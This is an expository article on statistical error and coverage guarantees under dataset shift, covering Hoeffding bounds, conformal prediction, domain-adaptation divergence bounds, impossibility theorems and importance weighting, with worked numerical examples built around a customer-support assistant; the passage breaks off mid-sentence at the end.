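# Error and coverage guarantees when the data distribution changes

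## What a statistical guarantee promises, and three ways the data can change

Developers test a machine-learning system on a limited number of cases and then use it on cases that nobody has checked. Statistical theory gives an upper limit on the error rate to expect later, based on the error rate in the test. For systems that report several candidate answers, it gives a lower limit on how often the correct one will be among them. The proofs assume very little about the system, which may be a short formula or a large neural network, but they require that the later cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

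This condition often fails in real use. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) defines dataset shift as a difference between training and test in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Its first example is an email filter that took some years to develop and then receives different kinds of spam. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) gives the example of a classifier fitted to the ages and cholesterol levels of heart patients in Budapest, which works poorly for heart patients in Long Beach, California, because the two groups differ in age.

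### Drawing cases from one distribution

Suppose a company uses an assistant for customer support. Each case consists of an input x, the customer's question, and a correct label y, the right reply from the company's list of standard replies. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every such pair. It is like an urn full of slips, each with a question and its right reply, where more common questions appear on more slips. Drawing cases independently from one distribution is like taking out a slip, reading it, putting it back, and shaking the urn before drawing again. No draw affects the next, and the contents of the urn stay the same. Cases drawn this way are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

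A random sample of last month's questions comes close to that picture, but fifty messages from a single customer do not, because the first message makes the rest much easier to predict. Next year's questions may come from a different urn. The source distribution, P, is the distribution of the labelled cases that a developer used to train, calibrate or test the system. The target distribution, Q, is the distribution of the cases that the system handles in use. Textbook results assume that P and Q are the same.

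### A bound on the error

Let h be the assistant, R_P its true error (the probability that it gets a new case from P wrong) and R̂ the share of errors it made on n test cases. The standard limit on R_P comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In the one-sided form that Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_P ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

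With δ = 0.05, the margin on the right is 12.2 percentage points for 100 test cases, 3.9 points for 1,000 and 1.2 points for 10,000. The 95% refers to the random draw of the test set. If many developers each drew their own test set from P and computed the limit, it would hold for at least 95% of them on average.

The proof bounds the gap Δ = R_P − R̂. Each test case counts as 0 or 1 and the cases are independent, so the average of exp(λΔ) over all possible test sets is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) for any positive λ. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so Δ ≤ λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing the λ that minimizes the right-hand side gives the formula above.

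The first step depends on P. The gap Δ averages to zero only because the test cases come from P and R_P is the error under P. If we replace R_P with the target error R_Q, the gap averages to R_Q − R_P, which we cannot estimate from test cases from P, however many we have. Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that the inequality limits how far the measured error can be from its own true risk and does not apply to other risks.

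A second condition, unrelated to shift, is that the developer must choose h before looking at the test cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains why the inequality does not apply to a classifier's own training data. Training fits the classifier to those cases, so the expected value of its average error on them is no longer the true error. Choosing among versions on the test set causes a similar problem, but its effect on the margin can be calculated. For a list of |H| candidates, Kouw and Loog give a bound in which ln|H| + ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). A developer who tries 100 versions on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best therefore has a margin of 6.4 points instead of 3.9.

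### Prediction sets and exchangeability

Some systems report a prediction set, which is a set of candidate answers, instead of a single answer. The set's coverage is the probability that it contains the correct answer, and developers write the level they promise as 1 − α. Conformal prediction chooses the size of these sets so that they reach the promised coverage. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) trace split conformal prediction, the most commonly used version, to work published in 2002.

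1. The developer trains a model on one body of data and chooses a score s(x, y), a number that grows as the answer y fits the question x less well. For a classifier, a common choice is the model's estimated probability of y with a minus sign in front.
2. The developer takes n further labelled cases, the calibration set, which played no part in the training, and computes the score of the correct answer in each.
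3. The developer sorts these n scores from low to high and picks the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q̂. With 999 calibration cases and a promise of 90%, it is the 900th.
4. For a new question x, the system returns every answer y whose score s(x, y) is at most q̂.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, for any model, any score and any n. A poor model produces larger sets, and so does a very small calibration set. With fewer than nine calibration cases and a 90% guarantee, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the system has to return every possible answer.

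The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. So do cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new case's score is equally likely to take any rank from first to last (ties aside). The correct answer is in the set exactly when that rank is no higher than the position in step 3. With 999 calibration cases, this is true for 900 of the 1,000 equally likely ranks. The argument holds however good or bad the model is, but it fails if the new case tends to have a higher score than the calibration cases, which can happen when the distribution changes.

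Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and each developer has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the n calibration cases are drawn independently, the scores have no ties, and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, then the coverage a developer actually obtains follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At a promised 90%, the standard deviation is about one percentage point with 999 calibration cases and three with 99, so a developer with the smaller set could have 85% coverage without knowing it. The chance that coverage falls more than Δ below the promised level is at most exp(−2nΔ²), which is another form of Hoeffding's margin.

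The guarantee is also an average over cases. Sets that cover 90% of all questions may cover nearly all questions of one kind and miss half of another, so a customer can't assume the 90% applies to their own question. The average stays the same as long as the proportions of the different kinds don't change.

### The assistant with new customers

Suppose that 95% of the questions in the company's test were about billing and 5% about legal matters, and that the assistant gets 2% of billing questions and 20% of legal questions wrong. Its prediction sets, which the company calibrated on the same mix, contain the right reply for 92% of billing questions and 52% of legal ones. The company then opens the assistant to a new group of customers, and half of all questions are now legal. The assistant and the right reply to each question stay the same, but legal questions are ten times as common as before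 and billing questions about half as common. These factors are the density ratio between Q and P. As a result, the assistant's average error rate rises and the average coverage of its prediction sets falls.

| | Billing questions | Legal questions | Tested mix, 95/5 | Mix in use, 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 11% |
| Coverage of the prediction sets | 92% | 52% | 90% | 72% |

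Suppose the developer had tested the assistant on 1,000 cases from the old mix and found 29 errors, or 2.9%. The one-sided 95% Hoeffding bound would then be about 6.8%. The error under P is below that bound, but the error under Q is 11%, far above it.

A sharper bound widens the gap between the guaranteed limit and the error that the new customers experience. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) describes an exact alternative for test sets, Langford's binomial tail inversion. Its limit is the highest true error rate at which 29 or fewer errors in 1,000 cases would still have a 5% chance, which is just under 4%. More test cases from the old mix would widen the gap further by pulling the limit down towards 2.9%. Both improvements reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a finite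 sample of P, but neither accounts for the change in the customer mix.

The prediction sets fail for the same reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a population of two groups in which the group with low scores is over-represented in the calibration data. The threshold q̂ is then too low for the population encountered in use. Here, billing questions, which are easy for the assistant, make up most of the calibration set and largely determine the threshold. Legal questions have higher scores, so the right reply often falls outside the prediction set.

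### Covariate, label and concept shift

Anything may differ between P and Q, and if everything did, the old data would be worthless. Proofs therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays fixed. The usual way to name the parts is to factorise the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which one can do in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The first product combines how often each input occurs with the probability of each label given that input, while the second combines how often each label occurs with the distribution of inputs that have that label.

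In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Kouw and Loog give the example of a surveyor who asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. People who live in the crowded centre are over-represented there and mostly answer yes. A door-to-door survey would reach more people from the outskirts, who answer no. The two surveys reach a different mix of residents, but the opinions in each place stay the same. The billing and legal example is also covariate shift if the questions within each topic stay the same kind. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists such a change in the proportions of fixed groups separately, as sub-population shift.

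In **label shift**, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. Suppose a factory adopts a new maintenance policy and its machines break down less often, but a machine with a given fault still produces the same sensor readings. A warning pattern appears in 80% of faulty machines and 5% of sound ones. When 10% of all machines are faulty, 64% of those showing the pattern are faulty. That share falls to 14% when only 1% of all machines are faulty. P(y | x) has changed, so a method that assumes covariate shift would go wrong in this factory.

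**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label for the same input. In a medical example from Kouw and Loog, a model predicts whether flu patients will recover or suffer complications, and more conditions are later counted as complications. The correct label can then change for a patient of the same age and health. For problems where the inputs determine the label, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term only when P(x) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses it when both P(y | x) and P(x | y) change, whether or not P(x) and P(y) do. This wider definition suits deployed systems better, because customers' questions can change at the same time as the correct replies.

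Real changes need not fit any of these definitions. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and notes that critics find them insufficient for common tasks. A developer also may not be able to tell which shift has occurred, because the available data are usually labelled cases from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. Covariate shift is compatible with any new pattern of inputs, at least where P has inputs of the same kind, and label shift is compatible with any pattern obtained by mixing the old classes in new proportions. If both explanations fit, only labels from Q can distinguish them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) likewise holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate the two.

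Concept shift can occur without changing the inputs. If the two labels in a binary task are swapped for every input, the unlabelled data do not change, but a classifier with an error of 2.9% now has an error of 97.1%.

The strength of any guarantee about Q depends on what the developer knows beyond the test results from P. Suppose the developer knows the assistant's error in each group, and knows that the questions within each group and their correct replies have not changed. If it also knows that the new mix is half and half, it can calculate the 11% error. If it doesn't know the mix, it can still guarantee that the error will not exceed 20%. If instead the correct replies may have changed, it cannot guarantee any limit below 100% until someone labels new cases. Kouw and Loog observe that in practice one has to assume a condition such as unchanged replies, so every classifier designed to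 adapt to a target will fail in some setting.

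## Error bounds from the distance between two distributions, and proofs that their terms are needed

The support company could calculate the assistant's new error because it knew the error on each topic and the new mix of topics. Developers often have only labelled cases from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. Domain adaptation is the study of how to do well on Q with such data. Its best-known theorems bound the target error by the source error plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Later theorems show that every learning method needs these added terms unless the developer makes another assumption to replace them.

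### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions of inputs is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of inputs:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(B) − Q(B)|, over all sets B of inputs

The distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no inputs in common. In the support example, billing questions fell from 95% to 50% of all questions, while the questions within each topic stayed the same. The two distributions differ most on the set of all billing questions, so the distance is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45.

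Suppose each input has one correct label, which the rule f_P gives under the source and the rule f_Q under the target. If the system h gets a target input wrong, then either h differs from f_P on that input or f_P differs from f_Q. Hence

R_Q(h) ≤ Q(h ≠ f_P) + Q(f_P ≠ f_Q)

where Q(h ≠ f_P) is the probability, under Q, of an input on which h and f_P differ. These inputs form a set, so their probability under Q is at most TV(P, Q) higher than their probability under P, which is the source error. This gives

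R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + TV(P, Q) + Q(f_P ≠ f_Q)

If we switch distributions first and then labelling rules, we get the same bound with P(f_P ≠ f_Q) as the last term, so the developer may use whichever disagreement is smaller. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts from this bound but states it with the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. The derivation does not need the factor of two, and *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) omits it.

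For the support assistant, the source error is 2.9%, the distance is 45%, and the disagreement is zero because the correct replies did not change. The bound is therefore 47.9%, while the true target error is 11%. If the inputs stay the same but every label in a two-label task is swapped, the distance is zero and the disagreement is 100%. The bound is then vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

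Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out two drawbacks of total variation. First, nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose a developer compares 10,000 old customer questions with 10,000 new ones, and no two are worded identically. The set of the 10,000 old questions contains all of the old sample and none of the new one, so the measured distance is 1, even if both samples came from the same distribution. Second, the maximum runs over all sets of inputs, including sets on which no realistic classifier would concentrate its errors, which makes the bound larger than necessary.

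### A distance that depends on the class of classifiers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues avoid both problems by considering fewer sets. Let H be the class of classifiers that the training method can choose from, for example all linear classifiers on a given list of features. For every pair h and h′ in H, there is a set of inputs on which the two disagree. The HΔH-divergence compares P and Q on these sets only:

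d(P, Q) = 2 · max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

Thresholds on a line are a simple class, in which each classifier labels every point to the left of some position t as 1 and every other point as 0. Two such classifiers label points differently on the interval between their thresholds, so the divergence for this class is twice the largest difference between an interval's probability under P and its probability under Q.

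The bound also needs a quantity that describes the labels. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of source and target error, and call that sum λ:

λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*)

Then every h in H satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The proof takes three steps.

1. If h gets a target input wrong, then h* gets it wrong too or h and h* disagree on it. So R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. Both h and h* belong to H, so by the definition of the divergence Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d(P, Q).
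3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

Combining the three inequalities gives the bound. Step 2, which moves from P to Q, compares the outputs of two classifiers and does not involve correct labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence. The bound depends on the target's labels only through λ.

The theorem does not assume covariate shift. If the labels are swapped, every classifier is right on the target exactly where it is wrong on the source, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. But λ can also be large when the correct labels have not changed, if H contains no classifier that fits both the source and the target.

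### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

To estimate the divergence, the developer labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1 and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Let e be this domain classifier's balanced error, the average of its error rates on the two groups. The set of inputs it marks as target contains a share 1 − (error on target inputs) of the target sample and a share (error on source inputs) of the source sample. These shares differ by 1 − 2e, so the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2e).

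With a balanced error of 0.35, the estimate is 2(1 − 0.7) = 0.6. If the source error is 0.05 and λ is 0.04, the bound is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.39. In the table, the source error and λ stay fixed while the domain classifier's error changes.

| Balanced error of the domain classifier | Half the divergence | Bound on the target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
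| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

In a task with two labels, a coin toss has an error of 0.5. The bound reaches 0.5 when the domain classifier's error is 0.295, and it is vacuous when that error is 0.01. The system may still work well in such a case. For example, if the new customers all mention a different product name, a domain classifier can separate old questions from new ones almost perfectly, even though the name may not affect the right reply.

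These figures ignore sampling error. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the true divergence exceeds the estimate by at most

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For thresholds v is 1, because no threshold labels the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. For half-planes in the plane it is 3, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates. With v = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.57 for 10,000 inputs from each side and 0.07 for a million. With v = 1,601, the value for the linear classifiers that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used in their own experiments, it is still 0.86 with a million inputs from each side.

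A more awkward problem is that the estimate can come out too low. The formula is exact only for the best possible domain classifier, and the search for it has to cover all the disagreement sets, not just the classifiers in H. In practice developers train an ordinary classifier from H, and it may not even be the best one in H, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate is a lower bound where the theorem requires an upper bound. The 0.39 above is therefore a guarantee only if 0.35 is the lowest error that any classifier of the required kind can reach.

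*A survey on domain adaptation theory* gives an example in which the estimated divergence depends heavily on the chosen class of classifiers. The source and target points are mixed together, and a linear classifier fails to tell them apart, but one with curved boundaries separates them fairly well.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their approach on classifying Amazon reviews of five kinds of product as positive or negative. They used clothing reviews as the target and trained linear domain classifiers to measure how far the other kinds were from clothing. Sentiment classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product made more errors on clothing. The bound ranked the sources usefully but did not predict the error, since the distance term alone was well above one half for books and DVDs. They had not expected it to predict the error, because they had far too few reviews for meaningful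 numbers.

### Why λ needs target labels

To estimate λ, the developer needs labelled target cases to measure the error of h* on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues observe that a developer with enough of these would not need to adapt a classifier from another source. In the review experiments they left λ out because they expected it to be negligible, since a single classifier that gives positive words a positive weight and negative words a negative weight should work for every kind of product. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of how people write reviews, which no measurement on unlabelled text could replace.

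A larger class H can make λ smaller because it is more likely to contain a classifier that fits both distributions. But it also has more disagreement sets, so the divergence stays the same or grows. If H contains every possible classifier and the labelling rule has not changed, λ is zero and half the divergence equals the total variation distance, so the bound reduces to the simple one. Some methods try to lower the divergence by training a network's internal representation until source and target inputs look alike, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample showing that this and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error.

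### Other losses and a different benchmark

The theorem above counts errors in tasks with two labels. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the approach to other ways of measuring loss, such as the number of hours by which a forecast of a repair time is off. Write L_P(h, h′) for the average loss between the outputs of h and h′ on source inputs, and L_Q(h, h′) for the same average on target inputs. Their discrepancy distance is

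disc(P, Q) = max |L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

When the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. It can also be estimated with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in H can fit random labels on the sampled inputs. Because this measure depends on the sample, it can give smaller margins of error than the VC dimension, which is the same for every distribution.

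Their bound replaces λ with something else. Let h_P be the best classifier in H for the source and h_Q the best for the target. For a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + L_P(h, h_P) + disc(P, Q) + L_P(h_P, h_Q)

A forecast's absolute error satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared error can violate it, because the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

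Neither bound is always better. If a class contains a single classifier with an error of 10% on both distributions, the discrepancy is zero and the bound of Mansour and colleagues is 10%, which is exact. The other bound includes the same error three times and gives 30%. But if h_P has an error of 0% on the source and 2% on the target, h_Q has an error of 1% on the target, and the two disagree on half of all source inputs, then λ is at most 0.02, while L_P(h_P, h_Q) is 0.5. For h_P, the bound of Mansour and colleagues is then higher than the other by about 0.49. Both bounds require some knowledge of the best classifier for the target, so both depend on target labels.

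Mansour and colleagues also suggest using the discrepancy to improve training. The developer weights the source cases to make the discrepancy between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs as small as possible, then trains on the weighted cases. But if a disagreement set contains 20% of the target inputs and no source cases, no choice of weights can bring the discrepancy below 0.2.

Researchers have since proposed many other measures of distance. According to *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024), many of them look unrelated but implicitly bound the same underlying quantities.

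### Interleaved points on a line

All these bounds hold for a developer who trains only on the source and uses the result on the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can avoid the extra terms in general under covariate shift, even one that uses the unlabelled target inputs during training.

One of their examples places 2n points on a line, alternating between target and source, with a target point at the far left. Each distribution is uniform over its own n points, and every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs under both distributions, so no input changes its label. Each classifier assigns 1 to points left of a threshold and 0 to points right of it.

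The disagreement sets are intervals. Because the points alternate, the numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one. The probabilities of an interval therefore differ by at most 1/n, and the divergence is 2/n. For λ, take a threshold with k target points and j source points to its left. It is wrong on the n − k target points to its right and on the j source points to its left, so its errors add up to 1 − (k − j)/n. The difference k − j is either 0 or 1, which makes λ equal to 1 − 1/n. (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues express both quantities through the spacing of the points, with looser constants.)

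With 1,000 points of each kind, the divergence is 0.002 and λ is 0.999. The best possible domain classifier has a balanced error of 0.4995, which is close to chance, so the two distributions look almost the same from unlabelled data. A developer who trains on the source can choose the threshold that labels everything 0, which has a source error of zero and a target error of 100%. The HΔH bound for this threshold is 0 + 1/n + (1 − 1/n) = 1, which is exactly its target error. A developer who knew only the source error and the divergence would have expected an error of 0.1%.

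### What the impossibility theorems claim

A learner, in these theorems, is any procedure that takes a sample of labelled source cases and a sample of unlabelled target inputs and produces a classifier. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove the following for any class H whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs:

For every ε > 0, there exist a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs such that, for every learner and every pair of sample sizes, there exists a labelling rule for the target with which

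- the HΔH-divergence is at most ε,
- covariate shift holds, and
- with probability at least 1/2 over the samples, the learner's classifier has a target error of at least 1/2.

The theorem fixes the two input distributions before the learner and the sample sizes, so the same pair of distributions can make any learner fail, however much data it has. The labelling rule is chosen last and may differ for each learner and each pair of sample sizes. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that always succeeds when the divergence is small and covariate shift holds. It does not claim that there is one task on which every learner fails, or that learners usually fail. For instance, a learner that labels every target point 1 would succeed in the interleaved example.

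The proof uses the interleaved points and two possible labeling rules for the target. One rule labels every target point 1, the other labels every target point 0, and both agree with every source label. The learner receives no target labels, so its data have the same distribution under both rules. Any classifier it produces misclassifies each target point under exactly one of the rules, so its two target errors add up to 1. Whatever data the learner receives, its target error is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one rule. So for at least one of the rules, the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

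Another theorem in the paper swaps the assumptions, allowing the divergence to be large but requiring λ to be at most ε. Some classifier in H then does well on both distributions, but the learner still has no guarantee. The theorem requires that, on some part of the input space, H contains at least three classifiers that can be ordered so that each labels as 1 everything the previous one does and more. Thresholds meet this condition, and the theorem also applies to linear classifiers.

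Together, the earlier bound and these theorems show that a small divergence and a small λ are jointly enough for ordinary training on the source to succeed. The covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition, and it adds nothing when both hold. These results concern worst cases, so they don't rule out methods that use more specific knowledge, as the support company did.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that covariate shift rules out very little in practice, even if labels never alternate from point to point. When there are far more possible inputs than cases in the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels in them is consistent with covariate shift. Support questions are an example, because customers rarely word a question in exactly the same way twice. To learn about new questions from the fact that the old ones keep their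 correct replies, the developer has to assume that similar questions have similar replies, which is not part of covariate shift.

Requiring overlap also does not help much. Overlap is the condition that whatever can occur under the target can also occur under the source. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that one can give every point in their examples a tiny probability under both distributions without changing the outcome. Overlap then holds, but the density ratio is so large that a source sample of ordinary size would contain almost no cases at the target's points.

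### Reweighting can help or harm

The theorem about a small λ came from two examples that also test the idea of weighting source cases to resemble the target. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their correct label is 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1, and each classifier again predicts 1 to the left of a threshold and 0 to the right.

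Without weights, the best threshold is 0.85. It is wrong only on source inputs above 0.95, which make up 5% of the source. A threshold at 1 would be wrong on 10%. With weights that match the target, nearly all the weight goes to source cases above 0.95, whose label is 1, and the best threshold moves to 1.

| Correct label of the target inputs | λ | Target error without weights | Target error with weights |
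|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the source | 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0% | 100% |

In both tasks, the developer sees the same labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, and so cannot tell from them whether to use weights. The two tasks also have the same divergence, and λ is small in both.

In the second row, however, the correct label of inputs above 0.95 differs between source and target. This is concept shift, so someone who assumes covariate shift could dismiss the case. The proof of the theorem rules out this objection by interleaving the points above 0.95, so that the source uses only every other point and the target uses those in between. No target point in this region then has a source label that could differ from its target label, and both tasks satisfy covariate shift. Reweighting methods that treat neighbouring points as equivalent still move the threshold to 1, which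 succeeds in one task and fails in the other, as before.

### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible inputs

The interleaved examples rely on target inputs that are rare or absent in the source. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed that even strong overlap between source and target is not enough for adaptation to succeed at realistic sample sizes.

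Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the exact statement. Let X be any finite set of possible inputs. There is a class with VC dimension 1 such that no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of source cases and target inputs together is less than

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

for any ε and δ whose sum is below 1/2. This holds even if the learner knows that covariate shift holds, that no input is more than twice as likely under the target as under the source, and that some classifier in the class makes no errors on the target. Without any shift, a learner could master a class with VC dimension 1 from a number of cases that does not depend on |X|.

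For ε = δ = 0.05 and a million possible inputs, the formula gives 894 cases. But if 100 yes-or-no features describe each input, there are 2^100 possible inputs, and the learner needs about 10^15 cases.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Half of the inputs in a finite set X, chosen at random, are labelled 1, and the rest are labelled 0. The source is uniform over X. The target is uniform over one of the halves, so each of its inputs is twice as likely as under the source. Since all target inputs have the same label, the learner only has to choose between always answering 1 and always answering 0, and these two classifiers form a class with VC dimension 1. But the labels follow no pattern, so the learner can tell which classifier is right only if at least one target input also appears among the labelled source cases. With s source cases and t target inputs, the expected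 number of matches is s · t / |X|, which is well below 1 when both samples are much smaller than the square root of |X|. The same effect makes a shared birthday likely in a group of 23 people, although the year has 365 days.

Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which a learner can succeed with a total number of cases close to this lower limit. Most of these can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper, and the learner then needs only the usual number of labelled source cases for the VC dimension. Unlabelled target data provably help here, but the total is still enormous if there are many possible inputs. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, concludes that reweighting methods in general require unrealistically large samples.

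Assuming that labels seldom change between nearby inputs can remove the dependence on |X|. Under covariate shift and sufficient overlap, Ben-David bounds the expected target error of a learner that copies the label of the nearest source case. The bound is twice the lowest achievable error, plus a term for how often labels change abruptly and a term that shrinks as the number of source cases grows. With D features, halving the last term takes 2^(D+1) times as many source cases, or 2,048 times as many for ten features.

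Strong overlap is more useful if the developer knows a class that fits the source without error. Suppose no input is more than B times as likely under the target as under the source, and the correct labels have not changed. The inputs on which h is wrong are then also at most B times as likely under the target, so

R_Q(h) ≤ B · R_P(h)

With a suitable class of finite VC dimension, the developer can make the source error as small as it likes by collecting more source cases, and the target error falls with it. The developer needs no target data. In the random-label case above, the small class fits the target perfectly but does no better than chance on the source. With B = 2 and a source error of 50%, the inequality gives a limit of 100%. For the support assistant, legal questions became ten times as common, so B is 10, and a source error of 2.9% gives a limit of 29%. This is lower than the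 47.9% from total variation, but if the source error could not fall below 10%, the limit would be vacuous.

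## Importance weighting and its cost in sample size

The bound R_Q(h) ≤ B · R_P(h) uses only the largest value of the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). A developer who knows the ratio for every input can estimate the target error itself from labelled source cases by importance weighting, which counts each case in proportion to its ratio. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be very imprecise even with a million cases.

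### The weighting identity

Let ℓ be the loss of the system h on a case (x, y), for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The target error is the sum, over all possible cases, of the loss times the probability of the case:

R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both distributions, so Q(x, y) = Q(x) · P(y | x) = w(x) · P(x, y). Substituting this gives

R_Q(h) = Σ P(x, y) · w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) = E_P[ w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) ]

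where E_P stands for the average over the source distribution. The right-hand side involves only source cases and their weights.

Besides covariate shift, the identity requires overlap. Suppose 10% of the new customers' questions concern a topic that never came up in the test. No source case represents them, so the weighted average includes only the errors on the other 90% and can be up to ten points too low. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, describe missing overlap as typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning.

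In the support example, legal questions have a weight of 10 and billing questions a weight of 0.526. If the 29 errors in the company's 1,000 test cases were 19 on billing questions and 10 on legal ones, the weighted error is (19 × 0.526 + 10 × 10) / 1,000 = 11%, the true target error. The company does not need to label any questions from the new customers to compute it. The identity holds for any average, so reweighting the prediction sets' 90% coverage in the same way gives the 72% that the new customers get.

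### Weights in training

Developers can also train a model by minimizing the weighted error. Shimodaira studied this for models with a fixed set of parameters in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) that Shimodaira showed weights matter when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels.

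Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the developer fits a straight line by least squares. The source inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target inputs are normal with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The best line is y = 1 for the source and y = 2x for the target. On the target, the average squared error is 7 for y = 1 and 2 for y = 2x. As the source sample grows, unweighted training approaches y = 1, while weighted training approaches y = 2x.

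A developer who fits a quadratic curve does not have this problem. The true curve has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss under any distribution of inputs. In *Lecture 3*, Tian (2024) gives this argument for models trained by maximum likelihood. With enough data, unweighted training finds the true curve, and weights mostly add noise.

### Effective sample size

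The average weight under P is always 1, because the target probabilities add up to 1. The weighted estimate is less precise when the weights vary widely around that average. In the company's test, 50 legal questions carry half the total weight, and one more error among them would raise the estimate by one percentage point. The standard deviation of the weighted estimate is 3.2 points, whereas it would be 1.0 with 1,000 labelled cases from the new customers.

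The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted cases that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = n / E_P[w²]

In the support example, the second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], is 0.95 × 0.526² + 0.05 × 10² = 5.26, so 1,000 cases give an effective sample size of 1,000 / 5.26, or about 190.

The formula is a good approximation if the loss is unrelated to the weight and the developer divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. The variance is then about E_P[w²] times that of an unweighted average. But the assistant makes most of its errors on the heavily weighted legal questions, so the 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of only about 100 when the developer estimates its error rate with the plain weighted average.

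Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, derived a guarantee from the second moment. Let R̂_w be the weighted error on n source cases and M the largest possible weight. For a system chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

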